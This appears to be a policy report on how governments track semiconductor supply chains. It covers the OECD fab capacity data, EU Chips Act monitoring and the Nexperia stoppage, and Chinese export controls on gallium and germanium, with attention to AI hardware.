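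Most of the database probably goes out of date slowly, because 13 start-ups are few beside 1,326 fabs in production. The parts relevant to AI go out of date faster, because much of the investment goes there and the fabs are large. The average advanced logic fab has a capacity of 72,000 wafers a month in eight-inch equivalents, compared with 47,000 for mature logic, and some planned memory fabs would have up to 450,000.

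Missing detail is a bigger problem than old data for anyone who needs a second supplier. Foundries adapt a process of a given feature size to different uses, and neither SEMI nor TechInsights consistently records these variants. The OECD gives the example of a company that needs another source for a power-management chip made with a 40-nanometre process called BCD, which combines analog, digital and power circuits. A 40-nanometre line set up for radio chips would be of little use to that company. The database could show plenty of capacity at 40 nanometres even if no other supplier could make the company's chip.

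SEMI gives only one feature size per fab, which also tends to exaggerate capacity at the smallest sizes. If a fab makes most of its wafers at 130 nanometres and a few at 40, all its capacity may count as 40. The OECD reduces this error by grouping sizes into ranges, but then it cannot answer questions about a specific process, such as 28-nanometre logic.

For China, by contrast, the database probably understates capacity, because some data sellers added investments in Chinese fabs only after the press had reported them. China already leads in mature logic, analog and power chips, so a correction would widen its lead there. A correction could matter more in advanced logic, where China's recorded capacity is only 0.39 million and even a few missing fabs would change the total considerably.

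The database does not cover packaging. The OECD began with the front end because that stage needs the most capital and has received the most government attention. It acknowledges that wafer capacity alone is becoming a less complete measure as advanced packaging grows more important. For AI accelerators, this gap was already serious in late 2024, when packaging was the tightest constraint.

Figures for future fabs are the least reliable. The chip maker ams-OSRAM began an expansion in Kulim, Malaysia, in 2022. The 2023 data listed it as highly likely to start production in the fourth quarter, but the company scaled back its plans in 2024, and in later editions production was no longer expected in the near future. The OECD found similar patterns for Intel's fab in Magdeburg, Germany, and Samsung's in Pyeongtaek, South Korea. The last column of the table therefore reflects companies' intentions.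 Its figures may be too high where companies cancel plants and too low where they have announced new ones since September 2025.

None of the estimates has a confidence interval. The OECD argues that one would be meaningless because many of the figures are the data sellers' educated guesses rather than observations. That is a good reason to omit a conventional interval, but readers still need some idea of how wrong the numbers could be. Where SEMI and TechInsights cover the same fabs, the OECD could publish the difference between their totals for each economy. A large difference would be a useful warning, though a small one would not prove much, since both sellers may rely on the same rumours.

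The OECD's contracts also limit how much detail it can publish, because they forbid it to disclose data on individual firms. In a finer breakdown, more of the totals would cover only one company. The restriction is therefore tightest in the most concentrated markets, where governments most need the details.

### Where suppliers are based and where they produce

A map of dependencies can also be wrong if it assigns production to the country where a company has its headquarters. The OECD avoids this for fabs by recording each one's location, but it found that commercial data on ownership are poor. STMicroelectronics, for example, is incorporated in the Netherlands and headquartered in Switzerland, and has fabs in Singapore, France and Italy, with its largest capacity in Singapore. Most datasets list it as Swiss or Italian.

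In October 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) compared where US chip makers' suppliers are based with where they produce. US chip makers spend about 27 billion dollars a year on equipment and materials, and 95 per cent of the money goes to companies based in the United States, Europe or Japan. But Liang and Wang (2026) report in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* that suppliers make or assemble only 68 per cent of these inputs in those places. More than 8 billion dollars' worth a year therefore comes from factories elsewhere.

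Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5 per cent of the inputs originate in China. Suppliers headquartered outside the United States, Europe and Japan together account for only 5 per cent. An official who looked only at where companies are headquartered would therefore have missed much of the dependence on Chinese factories.

The 68 per cent figure may make supply look safer than it is, because it includes goods that suppliers only assemble in these regions. A machine put together in Japan, for example, can contain parts from China. The SIA also has an interest in the subject, since its members would pay more if the government put tariffs on imported inputs. But its members buy these inputs, so they are better placed than most to find out where their suppliers produce.

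A government enforcing export controls still needs to know where a chip company is based and which laws apply to it. To assess the risk from an earthquake or a blocked port, it needs to know where the factories are, whoever owns them. The best database would record both headquarters and factory locations, as the OECD plans to do more carefully in future.

### Links between AI companies

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps relationships between companies instead of factories. The researchers started with 36 developers of large AI models and searched Google for news, press releases and company blogs about them, one month at a time from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract from each page who supplied, financed, owned or worked with whom. By October 2026 they had more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after they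 removed those that appeared fewer than three times.

The result is a graph in which each organisation is a point and each relationship is a line. A line from *u* to *v* means that *u* provides something to *v*, such as chips, computing power or money. If TSMC makes chips for Nvidia and Nvidia sells them to a cloud company, the lines lead from TSMC to the cloud company even if the two never deal directly. A stoppage at TSMC could affect every organisation that the lines from it reach. Relationships without a clear direction, such as partnerships, run both ways.

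This map has two advantages over the OECD's. The software updates it regularly, and each relationship links to its source so readers can check it. Outsiders cannot inspect the fab data behind the OECD's totals. But the map omits private deals, and its coverage is densest around the large model developers where the search began. A small maker of substrates or specialty gases will appear only if one of the documents mentions it, even if its customers depend on it completely.

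The lines also do not show quantities, which are needed to measure dependence. From a line between a memory maker and an accelerator designer, an official cannot tell whether the supplier provides a tenth of the designer's HBM or all of it. Companies also announce new contracts far more readily than late deliveries. The map is therefore a good starting point for deciding whom to survey, but a poor basis for estimating the damage from a stoppage.

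### Subsidies, second sources and shortages

Year-old figures are good enough for many decisions about which kinds of fab to subsidize, because fabs take years to build. The OECD found no planned additions in mature logic in the United States, Taiwan or South Korea, while China planned to add three times as much as Japan and Germany combined. That is useful to an American official who worries about dependence on Chinese foundries, and probably would be even if some of the Chinese plants opened six months late.

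The same data cannot settle whether a subsidy is worthwhile. SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), written with Boston Consulting Group, projects that the US share of world fab capacity will rise from 10 per cent to 14 per cent by 2032, but would have fallen to 8 per cent without government action. A database of fabs can help test the 14 per cent figure as plants open, but not the 8 per cent figure, which depends on what companies would have done otherwise. To know whether more fabs are needed at all, officials also require figures on demand, which the OECD plans to add.

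For planning diversification, the map can show that a type of chip comes from few places and that a new fab in one of them would not spread the risk. It cannot identify a second source for a particular chip, because it lacks data on process technologies. The OECD concludes that current commercial datasets "are not sufficient for answering key policy questions". The Commerce Department did better on this point in its survey of mature-node chips, where it asked suppliers whether another foundry was available.

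The OECD's database is of little help once a shortage has begun. On 1 July 2026, during a worldwide shortage of memory chips, SEMI wrote to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, warning that government attempts to influence prices or capacity would make the shortage worse, according to DIGITIMES's *SEMI致函川普政府 示警美方過度干預將惡化記憶體晶片荒* (2026). SEMI represents companies that would dislike such intervention, so the Treasury had reason to check the claim. But the database lacks the figures it would have needed: current output, stocks and orders, and the split of DRAM production between HBM and ordinary memory.

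Updating the database more often would not solve the problem. If a power cut stopped a fab, even a daily edition would show no change, because capacity in wafer starts per month measures what the fab can do when it runs. The early warning that governments are now asked to provide under EU law needs data that change with production. Capacity data are more useful before a crisis. In the tabletop exercises that the OECD's network runs, for instance, officials can use them to work out which plants they would need to call and which of those could not replace the missing chips.

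## The European Union's monitoring of chip supply and the Nexperia stoppage

The OECD's database describes what fabs can make, but a government that wants warning of a shortage needs figures on current deliveries and stocks. The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 tried to organise the collection of these figures, but it lets companies withhold them until the member states formally declare a crisis. In October 2025 China halted exports from the local operations of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, though the member states never declared a crisis. In June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed collecting information earlier, mostly through a database that companies would run themselves.

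### From voluntary answers to compulsory ones

Under Article 19 of the Act, the Commission maps the Union's chip sector, mainly from public and commercial data, to find out which industries depend on which chips and where the bottlenecks are. It uses the map to draw up a list of early-warning indicators. Under Article 20, it monitors these indicators with national authorities and invites companies to contribute what they know. Companies can decline to provide information under either article.

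The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would replace the Act but keep much of this system. Its examples of possible indicators include unusual increases in lead times, price surges, natural disasters, export restrictions and takeovers of important suppliers. Officials can follow some of these in the news, but lead times are harder to track because buyers and sellers hold the figures.

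Under Article 22, a national authority that learns of a risk of serious disruption must alert the Commission. The Commission then calls an extraordinary meeting of the European Semiconductor Board, a group of member-state representatives that it chairs. The Board discusses how severe the problem is, whether governments should buy chips jointly and whether to start the crisis procedure. The Commission also consults foreign governments, but at this stage it still cannot make a company reveal its inventory.

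Article 25 lets the Commission require companies to report their production capabilities, capacity and current disruptions, but only during a "crisis stage". The Council, where the member states' governments vote, activates this stage by qualified majority. It can do so only if disruptions are causing significant shortages that keep critical sectors from getting, repairing or maintaining essential products, with serious effects on society, the economy or security. The crisis stage lasts up to 12 months unless the Council extends it.

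This sequence is somewhat circular, because the Commission needs concrete and reliable evidence of a severe shortage before it can propose the crisis stage, but much of the best evidence is in company records that it can demand only afterwards. A chip shortage could also close car plants across Europe without meeting the second condition, because the critical sectors include energy, health, transport and digital infrastructure, but not car manufacturing.

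### Should officials or companies do the monitoring?

The Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, now called interface, objected to the monitoring plan while the Act was still a draft. Its *Governments’ role in the global semiconductor value chain #1* (2022) argues that officials could neither obtain the detailed data they wanted nor interpret them.

On access, the think tank argued that companies share sensitive figures only with someone they trust, and only if they get something in return. The draft offered chip makers no obvious benefit and left unclear whether the Commission might pass their data to the US government. The think tank cited the American request of September 2021 as evidence that companies would hold back, since only 44 of the 164 respondents were semiconductor companies. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because chip production is so concentrated that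 44 companies can cover most of it, and nearly all the major producers replied. The incomplete answers that the Commerce Department had to follow up on are better evidence of reluctance.

The same paper illustrates the problem of interpretation with an earthquake that would stop production of a certain microcontroller. Whether a car plant has to close depends on whether another microcontroller fits the same product, how many the distributors and the carmaker have in stock, and whether another foundry can take over the work. The answers differ from one product to the next. The Commission had estimated that it would need nine additional full-time staff for the entire Act, including monitoring.

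Stiftung Neue Verantwortung also doubted that officials could forecast demand when specialists so often failed. It compared analysts' one-year forecasts of chip sales with actual sales from 2014 to 2021 and found an average error of around 6 per cent. Errors above 10 per cent were not unusual. At the turn of 2015, every firm in the comparison predicted growth, but the market shrank. Even a perfectly informed official cannot adjust a company's inventory, find it a substitute chip or move its production. The think tank therefore wanted governments to set transparency standards and keep a long-term map of dependencies, and to leave day-to-day monitoring to chip makers and their customers.

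The Commission had already argued in a 2022 working document that industry's own schemes "look only at individual supply chains" and leave out some of the industries that use chips. A carmaker may know its own stocks well but not know that a maker of medical equipment depends on the same packaging plant. It also has little reason to find out, because it does not bear the full losses that a shortage causes others. Competitors who wanted to pool such information would also have to be careful about antitrust law.

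Both sides had a point, but the argument about access turned out to be the strongest and the argument from forecasting the weakest. Errors in predicting the whole market's sales do not show that officials would fail at the simpler task of finding out who depends on a given plant and how long their stocks would last. Those are the figures that matter when supply stops suddenly, and officials can collect them without forecasting demand.

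### How the Nexperia stoppage unfolded

Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other basic components that often cost a few cents or less. It processes many of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but in 2025 it sent about 70 per cent of its European-made chips to China for packaging, mainly at its own plant in Dongguan. The Chinese electronics group Wingtech has owned the company since 2019.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the 1952 Goods Availability Act, which allowed him to block or reverse decisions by Nexperia's management. He cited serious shortcomings in how the company was run and feared that Europe would lose its technology and production capacity. The next day an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. The minister did not announce his order until 12 October. The announcement said the company's regular production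 could continue.

By then China's commerce ministry had already prohibited Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished components and sub-assemblies made in China. Nexperia knew of the 4 October ban at once, but many of its customers learned of it only on 10 October, when the company told them it could no longer guarantee deliveries. The six-day delay took up a large part of the warning time for any customer with a few weeks of stock.

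ACEA, the European carmakers' association, gave the first public estimate of stocks on 16 October, when it said it expected existing supplies of Nexperia chips to last only a few weeks. Carmakers already bought the same types of chip from other companies, but approving a new supplier for a specific part and building up production would take several months. The estimate covered the whole industry, and individual carmakers had trouble working out their own position. Volkswagen, for example, received Nexperia chips only in parts bought from its suppliers.

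Meanwhile, the company was splitting in two. In mid-October, Nexperia's Chinese unit told its staff that they could disregard instructions from the Dutch headquarters. On 26 October the headquarters stopped sending wafers to the Dongguan plant, saying it had not kept to the agreed payment terms. Ending the Chinese export ban would then no longer have been enough on its own to restore normal supply. The Chinese unit claimed to have enough finished and part-finished goods to meet orders until the end of the year and beyond, but outsiders could not check this.

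On 28 October, 24 days after the export halt, Honda stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, and it also reduced output in the United States and Canada. ACEA, a trade association, surveyed its members the same week and reported on 29 October that some expected their assembly lines to stop within days. This quick survey was probably the best information on stocks that anyone in Brussels had.

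The export halt eased for political reasons. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and on 1 November the White House announced that China would let shipments from Nexperia's Chinese plants resume. China's commerce ministry said the same day that it would consider exemptions, and on 9 November confirmed that it had exempted chips for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. But the dispute over wafers continued, and in December Honda announced further short stoppages in Japan and China because it lacked chips.

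Ordinary trade statistics would have come too late to give warning. With the 35-day lag used in the earlier examples, the monthly figure for October would have appeared on 5 December, 26 days after China confirmed the exemptions.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanies the proposed law, credits the Semiconductor Board with improving the exchange of information about the Nexperia disruption. But the Commission could not require anyone to report stocks, and national authorities had only partial information because the stoppage affected car industries in several member states.

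The case supports Stiftung Neue Verantwortung on one point, since companies and their association knew more than the Commission and knew it sooner. But it contradicts the think tank's description of governments as "bystanders" to the supply chain. One government intervened in the company, another blocked its exports and a third helped to negotiate their release. The Dutch ministry most needed information before 30 September, when it could still have weighed the risk of retaliation and asked carmakers' suppliers how long they would last without supplies from Dongguan. Even a year-old map of where Nexperia packaged its chips and who used them would have been enough for that, without daily monitoring.

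### Cheap car chips and AI accelerators

Nexperia's products are very different from AI accelerators, so the case cannot show how long a data-centre operator could manage without new accelerators, or how soon a stoppage at TSMC or SK hynix would become known. A car plant stops at once if it lacks one component, whereas a data centre that gets no new accelerators keeps running the ones it has and only its expansion is delayed. Accelerators also have far fewer buyers than diodes, and the largest buyers deal directly with the makers of processors and memory.

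The memory shortage has been well known. The European Commission cites February 2026 estimates by the research firm IBS in which supply covers only 56 to 66 per cent of HBM demand over the periods shown. An earlier warning would have helped European buyers place orders sooner, but it would not have given them a local supplier, because Europe has no maker of DRAM or HBM.

In AI hardware too, a cheap input can hold up an expensive product. AI servers also contain simple power components, and packaging the accelerator depends on materials with very few suppliers. According to the European Commission, the Japanese company Ajinomoto has about 95 per cent of the market for ABF, the insulating film in the substrates beneath advanced processors, and Nittobo, also Japanese, has about 90 per cent of the market for T-glass. An official who watched only Nvidia and TSMC could miss a stoppage at Ajinomoto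 or Nittobo, much as one who watched only Nexperia's wafer plants in Europe would have missed the stoppage at Dongguan.

A shortage that disabled data centres could also meet the legal conditions for the crisis stage more easily than one that closed car plants, because digital infrastructure is among the critical sectors. A shortage that only slowed the growth of AI computing probably would not meet them, because existing services would continue.

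### What the Commission concluded in 2026

In its assessment of the Act, the European Commission calls the monitoring and crisis rules largely reactive. Most tools become available only in the crisis stage, preventive steps are limited, and the law does not specify when officials should step in. The Commission also lacks information, mostly about supplier relationships, capacities and inventories. Without it, the Commission finds it "almost impossible to assess when to intervene".

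The clearest evidence comes from a risk assessment of advanced semiconductors that the Commission and the member states carried out under the EU's 2023 economic security strategy. They used surveys, workshops and interviews to ask about chip use, stocks, suppliers, customers and user industries. Companies did not have to answer, and the Commission reports that this limited the information it received. The assessment could not show the structure of the supply chain in enough detail to identify critical dependencies or potential bottlenecks. This failure is more relevant to AI than the Nexperia case because it concerned advanced chips and did not happen in the confusion of an emergency.

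The think tank had predicted in 2022 that companies would share very little. It had also warned about the lack of staff, and the Commission now describes its own specialist staff and analytical expertise as insufficient. But the two draw different conclusions from the same difficulty. For the think tank, reluctant companies were a reason to leave monitoring to industry. The Commission took their reluctance as a reason to seek a power to compel answers before a crisis, and pointed to the United States, which has one. (It cites the Trade Act of 1974, although the compulsory chip surveys rest on the Defense Production Act.)

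Participants in the Commission's evaluation also thought that the Act concentrated too much on the front end of chipmaking and overlooked substrates, specialty chemicals, advanced packaging and circuit boards. The Nexperia stoppage supports their view, because the company kept producing wafers in Europe while its packaged chips were stuck in China. More data on European fabs would have been falsely reassuring.

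The European Commission considered going much further than it eventually proposed, with an option that would have let it demand detailed, confidential figures from any chip company at any time. It rejected this option and a separate obligation on operators of critical infrastructure to use trusted chips, citing for both an overlap with other laws, such as those on cybersecurity, and possible harm to the competitiveness of European industries that use chips. The overlap is easy to see for trusted chips, but it is much less clear for supply data, such as how many weeks of diodes a car supplier has in stock.

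### A platform that companies would run

The European Commission's *Proposal for the Chips Act 2.0* (2026), adopted on 3 June, gives industry the main role in collecting data and keeps compulsory requests in reserve. It centres on the Business-to-Business Semiconductor Supply Chain Platform. Companies would upload information to a secure system, which would build a "digital twin", a computer model of the supply chain. The Platform would use the model for stress tests, for example to see which industries would suffer if a plant or shipping route closed. It would also send its members early warnings and show them resilience indicators on a dashboard.

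Unlike in the 2022 draft, members would get something in return for their data. The European Commission expects to spend about 70 million euros setting up and running the Platform, after which the companies would have to find a way to finance it themselves. The call for proposals would set only minimum requirements and would not specify exactly which data to collect, so the Platform might not hold stock figures at all.

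Joining would be voluntary for most companies. The exceptions are "strategic projects", large cross-border investments that the European Commission selects, and "European semiconductor technology initiatives", the first plants or processes of their kind in the Union. The impact assessment makes membership a condition of public funding for these projects. The introductory text of the Commission's proposal requires membership of every project with the official status, even those that receive no public money. In both versions the obligation falls mostly on new investments, so an established company could stay out even if it supplied half of Europe's car industry.

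Article 34 opens the Platform only to "domestic undertakings". The term covers European companies and those owned and controlled by companies from countries that have a trade agreement with the EU or have signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement. Chip makers from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should therefore be able to join. Chinese-owned companies would not, because China has not signed the procurement agreement and has no free-trade agreement with the EU.

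The compulsory part begins with an alert, well before the crisis stage. After consulting the Semiconductor Board, the Commission could request information in two steps. According to its assessment, it would first ask the Platform's legal representative for aggregate data. If the answer was not comprehensive enough, it could then send mandatory requests to individual companies that were not members. Article 38 of the proposal does not require this order and would let the Commission go to non-members straight away. That is an advantage in an emergency, although companies may press lawmakers to write the two steps into the law.

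According to the explanatory memorandum's passage on fundamental rights, the Commission may request information only after the crisis stage has begun. This contradicts Article 38 and looks like a remnant of the older rules. Another passage limits assessments before a crisis to qualitative ones, such as "stocks are low", which would be of little help to officials who have to judge whether car plants can keep running for one week or six.

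Members would be exempt from individual requests before the crisis stage, because the Commission would treat active participation in the Platform as fulfilling their duty to share information. The exemption gives companies a strong reason to join, but also a way to avoid awkward questions. The proposal does not define active participation, and the companies would strongly influence which data the Platform collects. A member could upload the names of its suppliers and leave out its stocks. The Commission could still ask about the stocks, but it could not compel the company to answer until the Council had activated the crisis stage.

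Much of the text concerns confidentiality. Members could see only their own data and anonymous aggregate reports, and could not exchange prices, costs, sales, production levels or capacities with each other. The Platform could answer requests for information only from the Commission, unless EU or national law obliged it to respond to someone else. Officials would have to treat what they learned as a professional secret and use it only for the purposes of the law. They could share aggregate information with foreign governments, but only under confidentiality agreements and in a form that revealed nothing about any individual company. This rule resolves the question about the US government that the think tank had raised in 2022.

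These safeguards probably have to be strict for competitors to take part, but they work against the Platform's purpose in the most concentrated markets. The Platform must give its members insights that nobody can trace to an individual company. HBM has three makers and ABF film has one dominant maker, so almost any useful figure about them would identify a company. The OECD has the same problem with its data on fabs.

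The European Commission estimates that answering a request would take a large company up to ten working days and cost it about 2,783 euros. The estimated total of up to 1.34 million euros per request implies that around 480 companies would have to reply. The burden is several times that of the American survey of 2024, but far smaller than the cost of a closed car plant. A company that deliberately or through gross negligence gave false or incomplete information, or missed the deadline, could be fined up to 300,000 euros, or 50,000 if it is small or medium-sized. A fine of that size might well not deter a large chip maker that wanted to hide something.

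### Nexperia under the proposed rules

Nexperia could not have joined the Platform because it is Chinese-owned, so the Commission could have sent it a compulsory request. The Dutch headquarters could then have reported which customers the company supplied and how much it packaged in Dongguan. But by mid-October the headquarters no longer controlled its Chinese unit, so it might not have known how many finished chips that unit had.

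The most important stocks were those held by Nexperia's customers. If the big car suppliers had been members, they would have been exempt from individual requests, and the Commission would have received an aggregate from the Platform. An aggregate can hide a company that is about to stop production. Suppose nine suppliers had enough chips for 30 days and the tenth had enough for three. The average would be just over 27 days, but any carmaker that relied on the tenth supplier would face a shortage before the end of the week.

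Timing would also have been tight. The Dutch authorities could have raised the alert on 10 October, when customers received Nexperia's notice. If the Board had met four days later and companies had been given two weeks to reply, the answers would have arrived on 28 October, the day Honda stopped production in Mexico. With an alert on 4 October, they would have arrived on 22 October, but officials would have needed to know about the export ban as soon as China issued it. A Platform that already held the data, including figures on stocks, could have provided answers within days.

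Even an immediate answer would not have produced replacement chips in time. ACEA estimated that approving other suppliers and building up production would take several months, while stocks lasted a few weeks, so *R* alone in the earlier formula was longer than the stock cover. Better figures could still have helped officials direct the remaining chips to the plants that needed them most, and might have strengthened the case for a quick settlement with China.

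The European Commission's proposal would have been most useful before September 2025. A stress test could have revealed how many European car parts depended on packaging in a single Chinese city, even if the report named no company. Under Article 32, the Commission could then have designated the car industry a "risk-prone sector" and recommended larger stocks or a second supplier for those parts. If the industry had not followed the advice, the Commission could have made such measures compulsory. The proposal mentions data centres as another possible risk-prone sector, so the same power could also apply to AI hardware. In a shortage like Nexperia's, Article 32 might help more than the Platform, but it would depend on the Platform, or somebody else, finding the weak point in time.

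The Chips Act 2.0 is still a proposal that the European Parliament and the Council must both approve, and either can change who must join the Platform and who must answer requests for information. The Commission also plans to issue a guide to managing chip crises by the middle of 2027. The 2023 Act applies until a new law takes effect. If another supplier stopped deliveries before then, the Commission would again have to ask companies to share their stock figures voluntarily.

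## Gallium and germanium under Chinese export controls

China eased the Nexperia export halt within weeks, but its controls on gallium and germanium date from August 2023. Even the slowest statistics have had time to appear since then, yet analysts still disagree about how much the controls harmed American industry.

### What the two metals do

Data centres need gallium and germanium mostly for the equipment around the accelerators. Power supplies use gallium nitride to convert electricity to the low voltages that processors need, because it can switch large currents quickly and wastes little energy as heat. Some of the lasers that carry data between servers are made of gallium arsenide, which emits light, as silicon hardly does. Germanium is used in optical fibre, where a little germanium dioxide in the glass core keeps the light from escaping. The US International Trade Commission (USITC)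 links germanium's growing importance to its ability to limit signal loss over long distances.

*Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026), a chapter of the US Geological Survey's annual summaries, lists fibre optics as the largest American use of germanium, ahead of infrared lenses, chips and solar cells. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) attributes 73 per cent of US gallium consumption to integrated circuits and 26 per cent to lasers, LEDs and similar devices. Neither breakdown separates data centres from phones, satellites or radar, so official figures cannot show how much of either metal AI uses. Military buyers compete for the same supply. A THAAD missile-defence battery needs roughly 77 kilograms of gallium, according to *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* (Hart and Funaiole).

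### Why by-products are hard to track

Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains on average about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. No known deposit is rich enough to support a gallium mine, according to the Atlantic Council's *Solving the US military's gallium dilemma requires turning trash into treasure*. The one exception, the Apex Mine in Utah, reopened in the 1980s to extract gallium and germanium and closed within two years. Most gallium therefore comes from plants that refine bauxite into alumina, and their output is

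*Q* = *B* × *g* × *r*

where *B* is the tonnage of bauxite they process, *g* its gallium content and *r* the share of the gallium that they recover. A plant that processes a million tonnes of average bauxite could produce 50 tonnes of gallium at the very most. *B* depends on demand for aluminium, so a higher gallium price mainly affects *r*, as more refineries install recovery equipment. Statistics on bauxite don't reveal *r*. For China's gallium output the USGS relies on Asian Metal, a commercial data firm.

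Schnebele estimates that China produced about 900 tonnes of gallium in 2025 and had the capacity to produce 1,600. Russia and Japan together produced nine tonnes. Idle plants in other countries could make another 100 tonnes a year.

Germanium comes mainly from zinc ores and some kinds of coal. A mine in Tennessee whose zinc concentrate contained germanium has been shut since November 2023. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that the fees smelters charge for processing zinc and lead have turned negative, which leaves them more dependent on selling by-products. If a smelter closes because of those fees, its germanium output is lost too, however high the germanium price.

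Most germanium producers don't publish their output. *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026) puts China's share of world production at about 60 per cent, while *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025) puts its share of refining at 92 per cent. The difference matters to anyone planning for a cut-off, because about two-fifths of supply would remain under the first figure and less than a tenth under the second.

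The markets are also so small that a single order can change a monthly total. American companies use about 19 tonnes of gallium a year and buy it under private contracts.

### From licences to a ban and a partial reopening

On 3 July 2023 China's commerce ministry announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan had since added their own limits on machines. The licensing rule did not officially single out any country, but Wachtmeister finds from Chinese customs data that exports of both metals to the United States and the Netherlands stopped at once, while shipments to other buyers resumed in October 2023.

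China's commerce ministry banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States on 3 December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip export controls again. The ban also applied to companies in other countries that pass Chinese material on to American buyers, a provision that Thomson Reuters' *China export ban of critical minerals to the US* describes as new in Chinese export rules. Licences for other destinations also became harder to get. Argus Media (2025) reported that exporters waited more than three months for approval, and that China exported 5,058 kilograms of germanium in the first half of 2025, down from 12,389 a year earlier.

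Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a truce on 30 October 2025. In early November the ministry suspended the ban until 27 November 2026. The White House described the deal as the de facto removal of all controls imposed since 2023, but the licensing rule remained in force. A prohibition on exports to American military users also remained, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

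Early in 2026 China stopped shipping gallium and germanium to Japan amid a dispute over Taiwan and security. In May it exported six tonnes of gallium to Japan and none to any other country (Nurmamat, *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*, 2026). Germanium exports to Japan were still on hold in June. In November the ministry extended the suspension of the ban on exports to the United States by only two months, to 27 January 2027 (People's Daily Online, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). On 8 December three unnamed sources told Reuters that China had approved its first gallium shipment to the United States since 2023. AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026) puts the shipment at less than a tonne, or at most about 5 per cent of annual American consumption.

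### Four sources, four delays

| Source | What it records | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| USGS annual tables | World output; US imports, consumption and stocks | 37 days after the year ends |
| Chinese customs data | Weight, value and destination of exports | About 20 days after the month ends |
| Price quotations | Spot prices by region and purity | Within days |
| Ministry notices | Which exports need a licence or are forbidden | On the day, or weeks before the rule takes effect |

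The USGS published *Mineral commodity summaries 2026* on 6 February 2026, which is quick for annual data, but a disruption that began on 1 January 2025 would by then have been in its 402nd day. This edition was the first to cover a full year under the ban, and it appeared about three months after China had suspended the ban. The USGS has also stopped publishing its more detailed yearbook tables while it moves its data to a new platform, according to its *Gallium statistics and information*.

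Chinese customs data are much more useful for early warning. American users held about 3,400 kilograms of gallium at the end of 2025, enough for 65 days at their usual rate of consumption. The customs figures appear 20 days after the month ends, so a stoppage on the first of a 31-day month would show up on day 51. The average user would then have two weeks left to find another supplier, which is useful but probably too short.

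Estimates of how far the controls have cut China's gallium exports depend on which customs categories are counted. Hart and Funaiole report that exports of unwrought gallium (raw metal, such as ingots) fell by 94 per cent in 2025, and conclude that little Chinese gallium is reaching world markets. Wachtmeister also looked at wrought gallium, which has been worked further, and found that average monthly exports from January 2024 to October 2025 were only 4 per cent below their level before the controls. AsiaOne reports that China exported more than 15 tonnes of gallium metal in October 2025, a year in which Wachtmeister found almost no unwrought exports. Most of that was therefore probably wrought metal, and the shortage was less complete than it appears from the unwrought figures.

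The problem is worse for germanium in Europe. Eurostat, the European Commission's statistical office, leaves germanium out of its review of trade in critical materials because the data do not distinguish it from zirconium.

Notices are the fastest source, and the July 2023 one gave buyers 29 days' warning. However, they describe what is legally allowed, not what officials will approve. The 2023 notice announced licensing, but in practice American buyers faced a ban. The 2025 notice lifted the ban, but China's records showed no gallium going to the United States for about a year afterward.

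### What rerouting does to the figures

Mirror statistics can reveal some of the metal that reaches American buyers through third countries. Suppose a Chinese company sells ten tonnes of gallium that end up in the United States. The records depend on the route and the paperwork:

| Route | China's exports | US imports | Gap in China–US trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 t to the US | 10 t from China | 0 |
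| Via a third country, true origin declared | 10 t to the third country | 10 t from China | 10 t |
| Via a third country, origin declared as that country | 10 t to the third country | 10 t from the third country | 0 |
| Labelled as zinc in China, as gallium on arrival, true origin declared | No gallium | 10 t from China | 10 t |

A gap between the two countries' records is thus a reason to look for rerouting, but the absence of a gap does not rule it out. For the case in the third row, an analyst has to compare the third country's exports to the United States with how much that country could have produced.

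US records show imports of both metals from China after China's own data stopped showing exports to the United States. China has reported no germanium metal exports to the United States since August 2023, but US records show some imports from China, at much lower levels than before, according to the Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Tracking China's Ban on Germanium Metal Exports* (2025). Hart and Funaiole found that US imports of unwrought gallium from China continued until March 2025, long after they had disappeared from China's export data. Metal shipped through a trading hub could produce this mismatch without any false declaration.

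Antimony, which China restricted in the same order, is the clearest example of rerouting under a new origin. From December 2024 to April 2025, the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, more than in almost the previous three years combined. BNN Bloomberg's *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (2025) reports that both countries rose into the top three markets for Chinese antimony during the same period. Neither mines much antimony, and each has a single smelter, one of which reopened only in April. The metal almost certainly came from China, though the shipping records don't prove it for any particular cargo.

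A similar calculation for gallium is less conclusive. The United States imported an estimated 25 tonnes of gallium metal in 2025, while Russia and Japan together produced nine tonnes of primary gallium. At least 16 tonnes must have come from recycled scrap, older stocks or Chinese metal. Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, the main sources that year, all have plants that recycle gallium from chipmaking waste. Some of them also refine imported Chinese gallium to a higher purity. Customs rules may then treat it as a product of the refining country, so trade data cannot always distinguish lawful processing from evasion.

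Import figures also make it easy to overestimate diversification. Kumar and Kotasthane report that China's share of US gallium metal imports fell from 55 per cent in 2016–19 to 18 per cent in 2021–24. Direct dependence fell, but China still produces almost all the world's primary gallium, so a long cut-off would eventually affect recyclers and refiners in other countries too.

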